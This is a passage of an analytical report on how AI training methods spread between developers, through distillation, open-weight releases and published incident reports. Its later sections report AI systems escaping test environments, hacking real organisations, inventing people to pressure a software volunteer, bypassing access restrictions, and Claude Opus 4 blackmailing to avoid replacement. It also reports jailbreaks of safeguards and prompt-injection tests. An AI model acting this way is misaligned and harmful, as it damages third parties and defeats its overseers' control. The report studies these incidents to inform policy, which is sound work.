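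A second group of projects skipped reinforcement learning and trained smaller models to imitate R1's solutions. This distillation, which DeepSeek permitted, required access to R1 but hardly any information from the paper. It was very effective. Light-R1's 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 72.6% of DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. With only 1,000 solutions, s1K-1.1 reached 56.7%.

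The scores are less precise than they look, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Only two of the distillation projects, Light-R1 and LIMO, explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data. Light-R1 also found questions from another maths benchmark in several of the other datasets.

The followers reproduced R1's method without reproducing the model itself. The largest model in the survey's comparisons of these projects had 72 billion weights, about a ninth of R1's size, and most of the training material was maths or code. Small experiments have since become very cheap. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the full experiment cost $5.44 on one rented chip. Applying the method to a model the size of R1 still takes a large cluster and engineers who can keep it running.

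Unlike EleutherAI in 2020, followers could also download a capable pretrained model from Alibaba and spend their money on the new part of the training. Cottier calls this kind of process a diffusion cascade, in which the release of related tools, datasets and smaller models makes a closed model easier to match. One company's open weights can therefore make another company's paper more useful, so how much a company loses by publishing a method depends partly on what its competitors have already released.

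### Learning that something works

DeepSeek matched o1 without a paper to follow. It may have needed little more than the news that o1 worked. Suppose a training project costs 50 and would be worth 150 if it succeeded. A company that gives it a 25% chance of success expects to lose 12.5 and doesn't start. Once a competitor has shown that something similar works, the company might put the chance at 80% and expect to gain 70. No disclosure law can do much to keep competitors from learning that a released model works, since any customer can see what it does. But a law that made developers publish test results for models they only use internally would let competitors learn this earlier.

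In his study of GPT-3, Cottier ranks publicity about the model's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six more months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the pattern of predictable improvement behind it. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months.

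Independent discovery probably played a part in R1 too. DeepSeek had published its version of reinforcement learning in 2024, months before o1. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, described training on checkable answers in its report on the Tulu 3 model. Moonshot AI published a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as R1, too soon to have copied DeepSeek's paper. All these teams had read much of the same earlier research, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot had seen o1 by the time they published.

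### Staff and leaks

Engineers who change jobs take with them the know-how that documents leave out. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Irving had moved to DeepMind before GPT-3 came out. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Nobody has measured how much such moves shorten an AI developer's lead, partly because there is no public record of what new employers learn from the engineers they hire.

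Leaks of the model itself seem to have mattered less in these cases. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his analysis because they did not appear to have been important up to then, but the leak of Meta's Llama a few months later showed that this could change quickly.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation was the most disputed way of copying AI methods in 2026. That February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors breaking its terms of service to distill Claude.

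In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and its predecessor, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later updates.

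The accused companies have said little. When a White House adviser accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, a Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two releases. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who pointed to the lack of published evidence and argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, did not respond when the state-owned *Global Times* asked for comment (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

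The Chinese government has answered more fully. Its foreign ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the US government of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims*).

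In the expanded version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek writes that it used no synthetic data to pretrain the underlying model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on the recent web may therefore learn a little from competitors' models without querying them. DeepSeek's statement covers only pretraining, so it does not settle whether the company used a competitor's answers in later training.

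The Moonshot employee's argument is weaker than it sounds. Fifteen days is far too short to train K3 from scratch but long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model, and the s1K-1.1 project shows that even 1,000 good solutions can make a large difference. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. None of this is evidence that Moonshot did either of these things.

Test results offer a little indirect evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of advanced hacking skills, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards turned off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that we would expect this if Moonshot had distilled Claude, because Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking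 than into ordinary programming, which would produce the same pattern.

If the explanation is right, distillation copies only what a product's users can see. Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or blocking some kinds of answer would limit what competitors can copy. Distillation would also be very different from having the weights, which hold whatever the model learned, including what its developer tries to stop it from showing.

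Even if all the allegations are true, the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The sixteen million exchanges could have been essential to the three companies' models, or could have saved them a few weeks of writing examples. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

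### What a case history can establish

Meta read OpenAI's paper and used Nvidia's free training code, and the Light-R1 team trained its model on R1's solutions. Case histories like these can show how a follower copied a method, but not how long it would have taken without the document. Cottier tries to estimate this, but he warns that his estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten and that he generalises from a few similar models.

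Case histories also leave out most failures and most secret successes. A university team that tried to copy the method in the R1 paper and gave up after a week probably published nothing. Google or Anthropic could have used an idea from the paper without telling anyone, and the closest rivals have the most reason to keep that secret.

Comparing the lags directly would also be misleading. DeepSeek took four months to match o1 with almost no information about its method. In the 100 days after R1, outside groups had DeepSeek's paper and weights, but the projects in the survey used the method only on much smaller models. This doesn't show that the paper was useless, because DeepSeek had its own large pretrained model, a computing cluster and staff already working on reinforcement learning, while many of the groups that copied R1 were universities and small companies. A fair test would compare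 similar followers with and without the document, but everyone could download R1's paper on the same day.

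## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score on a test and an open-weight model reaching it. DeepSeek, for example, took four months to match o1. The lag is calculated as the number of days between the open-weight model and the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. No other open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude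 Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Between open-weight releases, the lag grows by a day every day. If a new open-weight model came out every 100 days and was 64 days behind each time, the lag would climb from 64 to 164 days before falling back, and would average 114. Raschka's figures for earlier models (71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3) are lags at release, so they are shorter than a daily average would be. Counting from the announcement makes the lag even shorter. K3.1 Pro was 53 days behind when Moonshot announced it, 11 days before releasing the weights.

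Closed models' scores also rise in jumps, so a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. Suppose the best closed model's score reaches 320 in June and 340 in September. In December, an open-weight model that scores 320 is six months behind, but one that scores 321 is only three months behind, because no closed model scored that high until September.

### Results from several tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index. It also has a separate index for cybersecurity, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK and US governments run their own tests, and both have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026),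 from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covers mathematics, science and programming. Mozilla and Lyptus Research estimated lags from the length of the tasks that models can complete, as The Decoder reported.

| Source | Date | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general index | 4 months |
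| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Models released January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of mostly software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
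| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

CAISI's lags in the table are the times between the release of GLM-5.2 and the releases of the closed models that CAISI said it most resembled. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's indexes suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, although Epoch's hacking figure is for a later model.

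On AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

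In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The ExploitBench hacking test requires models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

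The two institutes did not convert K3's results into a lag in months. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so the measured gap is larger than the gap between K3 and what an ordinary customer can get from those models.

### Why the estimates differ

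The measured lag can range from nothing to half a year, depending on the test. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, this was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), so there was no lag on this test. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the same contrast.

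CAISI measured 57.2% on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both from April. GLM-5.3's score falls between them, which suggests a lag of about four months, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before they wrote. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

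CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also vary widely from test to test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
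| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

On the mathematics and science tests, all three models score close to the maximum, so the results barely distinguish them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so that developers can't train on its tasks. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI likewise notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The table alone can't confirm this, since GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. GLM-5.2 may trail on both benchmarks because they are hard enough to show differences that the easier tests don't.

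To combine its tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance at a task has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model only one ability score. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at building attacks therefore gets a score in between. This is one reason CAISI estimates hacking ability separately.

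The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, the average lag in early 2026 would be six months instead of four. Individual scores can be very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025), but its range of uncertainty runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

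All these methods start counting when a closed model becomes public, or when outsiders can first test it. Raschka and Epoch AI note that developers may have stronger models they have not released. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead over Moonshot would have been about five months when the K3.1 Pro weights came out, not 64 days. This could matter a great deal for a disclosure law, because a developer's methods are most valuable to competitors before the model is public.

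### What a lag in months can hide

A lag measures how far behind open-weight models are in time, but not how much closed models have improved in that time. The evaluator METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over an average lag of four months, the time horizons of closed models would therefore grow by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2.

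If the best closed model could handle 24-hour tasks, an open-weight model four months behind could handle tasks of about 11 hours, a gap of 13 hours. 3.6 months later, the figures would be 48 and 22 hours. The lag would still be four months, but the gap would have doubled to 26 hours.

If progress accelerates, a constant lag in months produces a growing ratio between the lengths of the tasks that closed and open-weight models can handle. Lyptus Research found that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open-weight models can at the slower rate, and twice as long at the faster rate.

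The factor of 2.2 is more reliable than the hours in the example. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would keep the factor between about 2.0 and 2.4. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

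Open-weight and closed models may also be improving at different speeds. Mozilla estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would make as much progress in a year as closed models make in about 17 months, enough to close a lag of 4.4 months. However, Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction, and METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months suggests closed models are improving at least as fast as open-weight models.

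The importance of the gap depends on the task. Mozilla estimated in September that both kinds of model could manage tasks of under eight hours and neither could manage tasks of more than twelve. A company with two-hour tasks would have lost little by using an open-weight model, while an attacker or researcher with a ten-hour task might have needed a closed one.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

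Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks suits every period. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era. This pattern rests on only two halvings, and they chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Still, if they are right, disclosing a new method would shorten the lag most at the start of an era, before competitors have worked it out for themselves.

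AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI's estimate of their general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. Epoch AI's two figures are averages over periods of very different length, so the change could easily be temporary.

### What the lag says about disclosure

AI developers' average transparency score fell sharply in 2025, but open-weight models stayed only a few months behind closed ones, and their lag in hacking shrank. If open-weight developers had relied heavily on what closed developers published, we might have expected them to fall further behind. But part of the drop came from changes to the transparency index, and Anthropic and Google scored only slightly lower. Open-weight developers may also have been using methods from earlier papers, and could have caught up faster if closed developers had published more.

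Closed developers seem to think that publishing documents would help their rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is only Anthropic's expectation, and the redacted evidence probably goes well beyond what any current law would require the company to publish.

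We would expect short lags with little disclosure if followers copied without documents, for example by distillation, but also if they made the same discoveries independently. GLM-5.3 could fit either explanation. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, with the pretrained model unchanged. Z.ai could have achieved these gains with its own reinforcement learning or by training on a competitor's answers. GLM-5.3's strong ExploitBench score is some evidence against simple copying, because Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking. However, the model may have become better at hacking by training on a competitor's answers about ordinary programming.

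Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on 3 December, although both companies could read the same system cards and papers. A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the gap, because Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies. Differences in staff, priorities and the use of answers from competitors' models could all have contributed.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart only if closed developers changed one source of information and left the others alone. The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

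| What closed developers do | If followers rely on documents | If followers rely on distillation | If followers progress independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing methods but keep selling access | Lag grows | Little change | Little change |
| Keep publishing methods but block answers on one skill | Little change | Lag grows for that skill | Little change |
| Release and publish nothing new for a year | Followers slow down as they catch up | Followers slow down as they catch up | Followers keep improving and may overtake |

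Suppose closed developers begin to block detailed answers about chip design but not about programming. Over the next year, the lag in chip design grows from four months to seven, while the lag in programming grows from four to five. The difference-in-differences estimate is that blocking added two months to the chip-design lag. Researchers would need private tests, so that tuning to benchmarks did not distort the lags, and would need to check that followers had not lost interest in chip design for some other reason. Existing filters are a poor experiment because developers block skills they consider dangerous, and followers may have less commercial reason to pursue those skills.

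If a law required developers to publish their training methods for one skill but not another, the same comparison would be possible for documents. The laws in California, New York and the EU do not do this.

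## Whether safety knowledge spreads along with capability

Open-weight models match the test scores of closed models within months, but they can do so without matching their safeguards. There are three kinds of safety knowledge: what dangerous things models can do, how to build safeguards, and what has already gone wrong.

| Release | Dangerous abilities | How to build safeguards | What has gone wrong |
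|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, often detailed | Names of safeguards and how well they work, seldom the method | Problems found before release |
| Technical report | Usually little | Sometimes a training method that others can copy | Failed training runs, if the developer admits to them |
| Weights | Nothing written, but anyone can run tests | The refusals trained into the model, but not the filters around it | Nothing |
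| Incident report | What a model did outside a planned test | The repairs the developer made | The main source |

System cards miss many incidents because companies publish them when they release a model, and problems often appear later. Anthropic also publishes separate reports between cards, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and a risk report every three to six months.

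### Safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks, as well as biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons development, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

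CAISI got more mixed results from the same model.

| Test | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most of them |
| 10 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
| Emails and documents with hidden instructions meant to take over the model | Resisted all the publicly known attacks; held out against custom-made ones longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |

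Each of the 30 hacking requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but the attack-building tasks did not, and a security engineer might ask for the same work to test a fix. If SaferAI's tasks also left the purpose open, its results are consistent with CAISI's.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but it tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison therefore shows what the public can get from each model, not how well each developer trains a model to refuse. Z.ai's own service might block more requests than the downloaded model does. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

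Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks or carrying out hacking operations in a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI. The institutes published this result on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they tested the safeguards before the public could alter the model. Safeguards also did little to impede UK AISI's earlier hacking tests of open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

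Safeguards on closed models vary too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested over two years, and protection differed between companies. These companies can all read one another's system cards, so reading about a safeguard is evidently not enough to make a developer match it.

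### Why a published safeguard may go unused

Copying a better training method improves a developer's product, whereas copying a safeguard mostly benefits other people while the developer pays for it. Suppose a safeguard against hacking costs $2 million to build and loses the developer another $3 million in sales because it sometimes refuses harmless requests. It would prevent $20 million of damage, of which only $1 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost trust. Society would gain $15 million, but the developer would lose $4 million. Even if publishing the whole method made the safeguard free to build, the developer would still lose $2 million by adopting it.

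Releasing a model's weights makes the safeguard less worthwhile, because people who want to misuse the model can remove the safeguard while ordinary users still put up with its mistakes. If it then prevented only $5 million of damage, even a developer that cared about everyone's losses equally would have no reason to spend $5 million on it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, but they think imperfect safeguards can reduce harm, especially in combination.

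Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a promising approach because the model then has less harmful knowledge for anyone to extract. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 project that filtered its data using less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why the results differ, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. More detailed model cards would help, and a competitor would probably learn little from the amount removed about how to build a stronger model.

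Casper and colleagues studied what open-weight developers report by reading the documents for the most popular model from each of ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released models in 2025.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the risks after someone modifies the model | 1 (gpt-oss) |
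| Training the model to resist harmful modification | 0 |
| Giving limited access before the full release | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The table understates these developers' safety work. A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and Casper and colleagues left out ordinary safety training, such as DeepSeek's rewards for harmless answers, and the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released. But the table shows how little another developer could learn from these companies about protecting a model after release.

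Some practices may have spread since then. Z.ai's documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. In August 2026, however, the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But a framework can be little more than a promise, and Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2.

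### Findings that others took up

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic says this disclosure led it to start searching its own hacking tests for similar cases two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic probably found these break-ins sooner because of OpenAI's disclosure.

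OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment, whereas Anthropic's problem was that somebody had mistakenly left Claude's test machines connected to the internet. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating the summer's incidents as repeats of the same failure, because they call for different responses. But knowing that such an incident had happened was enough for Anthropic to start looking through its own records, without a technical explanation from OpenAI.

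Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems. Irregular, an AI testing company, had run the tests for both Anthropic and Meta. Its spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026). But Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem privately on 27 July, so Meta might have found out even if Anthropic had published nothing.

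More detailed reports can help developers design new tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

By 31 August, Anthropic had built simulations based partly on this incident and OpenAI's. It used them to test a model it had deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks that made cheating possible. That model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies. None of the public Anthropic models it tested misbehaved as badly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company thanks OpenAI for sharing the details.

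Anthropic also published rules for outside testers in the same post, and at least one would be very easy for other developers to copy. Under that rule, testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false. This evidence of learning comes mostly from Anthropic's own account, and other developers may have learned just as much without saying so.

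Another finding that spread came from a May 2025 system card, in which Anthropic described a test set in a fictional office. Claude Opus 4 learned that a new system would replace it and resorted to blackmail. Other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and other models, according to O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*. Anthropic later tested frontier models in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

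The blackmail result also made alarming headlines, and Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. As in Verrecchia's model, a developer has less reason to disclose bad news if disclosure is costly. A law that required every developer to publish such results would at least stop the most open company from looking like the only one with a problem.

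Tests can also become less useful over time. In three scenarios about extreme misconduct, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being in a test so often that Anthropic left the full results out of its system card. Publishing tests might contribute to this problem, since developers train models on web pages that discuss earlier tests. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recognising tests in general, so keeping tests secret would not be enough to solve it.

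There is less evidence so far that other developers have used Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude. In one group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses, which makes it harder for other developers to turn the cases into tests.

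### Safety research that needs the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights, unlike people with hosted access, can examine its internal calculations, alter it to see what changes, and return to exactly the same version years later. Anthropic did some of this after the July incidents, when it inspected its models' internal states to find out whether they had represented their targets as real. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which would receive all the transcripts and could run the models. As described, that access would not let METR repeat the internal inspection.

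CAISI wanted to study how the downloaded version of GLM-5.2 would behave, so it needed the weights, because Z.ai's hosted service could have included extra filters. Before relying on its own copy, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Running the model privately also prevented Z.ai from seeing the sensitive biology questions or training a later model to refuse them.

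Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and they cite 2025 work by the company Goodfire as an example. Researchers still need expensive hardware to run such a model, and findings about its internals may not apply to a closed model with a different design.

### Who benefits from publication

Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models after safeguards kept leading American models from helping. Z.ai also offered to scan public software projects for bugs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

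Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The Decoder quotes UK AISI as warning that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

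An open-weight model helped Hugging Face defend itself when closed models refused, but a single case cannot show that defenders gain more than attackers. American developers could also have helped by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models.

The case for publishing documents is stronger. A criminal can learn from CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 will help build attacks, but could have found that out by asking the model. A hospital manager or legislator is much less likely to run such a test. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking also implies that defenders have a "short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*), which they can use only if somebody tells them about it.

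Incident reports inform lawmakers too. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote a letter about the break-ins by models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can still disclose selectively. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed, although two independent research firms published their own reports the same day.

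Detailed descriptions of safeguards are riskier to publish, since attackers can use them too. Casper and colleagues want developers to be more open about methods and evaluations, which would let others compare and improve safeguards. Developers could publish how well a safeguard works and share the sensitive details privately with other developers or a regulator. Anthropic handled its October incidents similarly. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but left some details out of the public report.

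## Models of who is delayed when weights are withheld

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its largest versions for several months, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics said this was futile, and two master's students soon built and published their own version.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have worked out the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another. They must also understand the research and have whatever else an attack needs. The same conditions apply to defenders, who must also find a solution. Whether defenders succeed depends on how many people look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it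 is to get everyone to adopt it.

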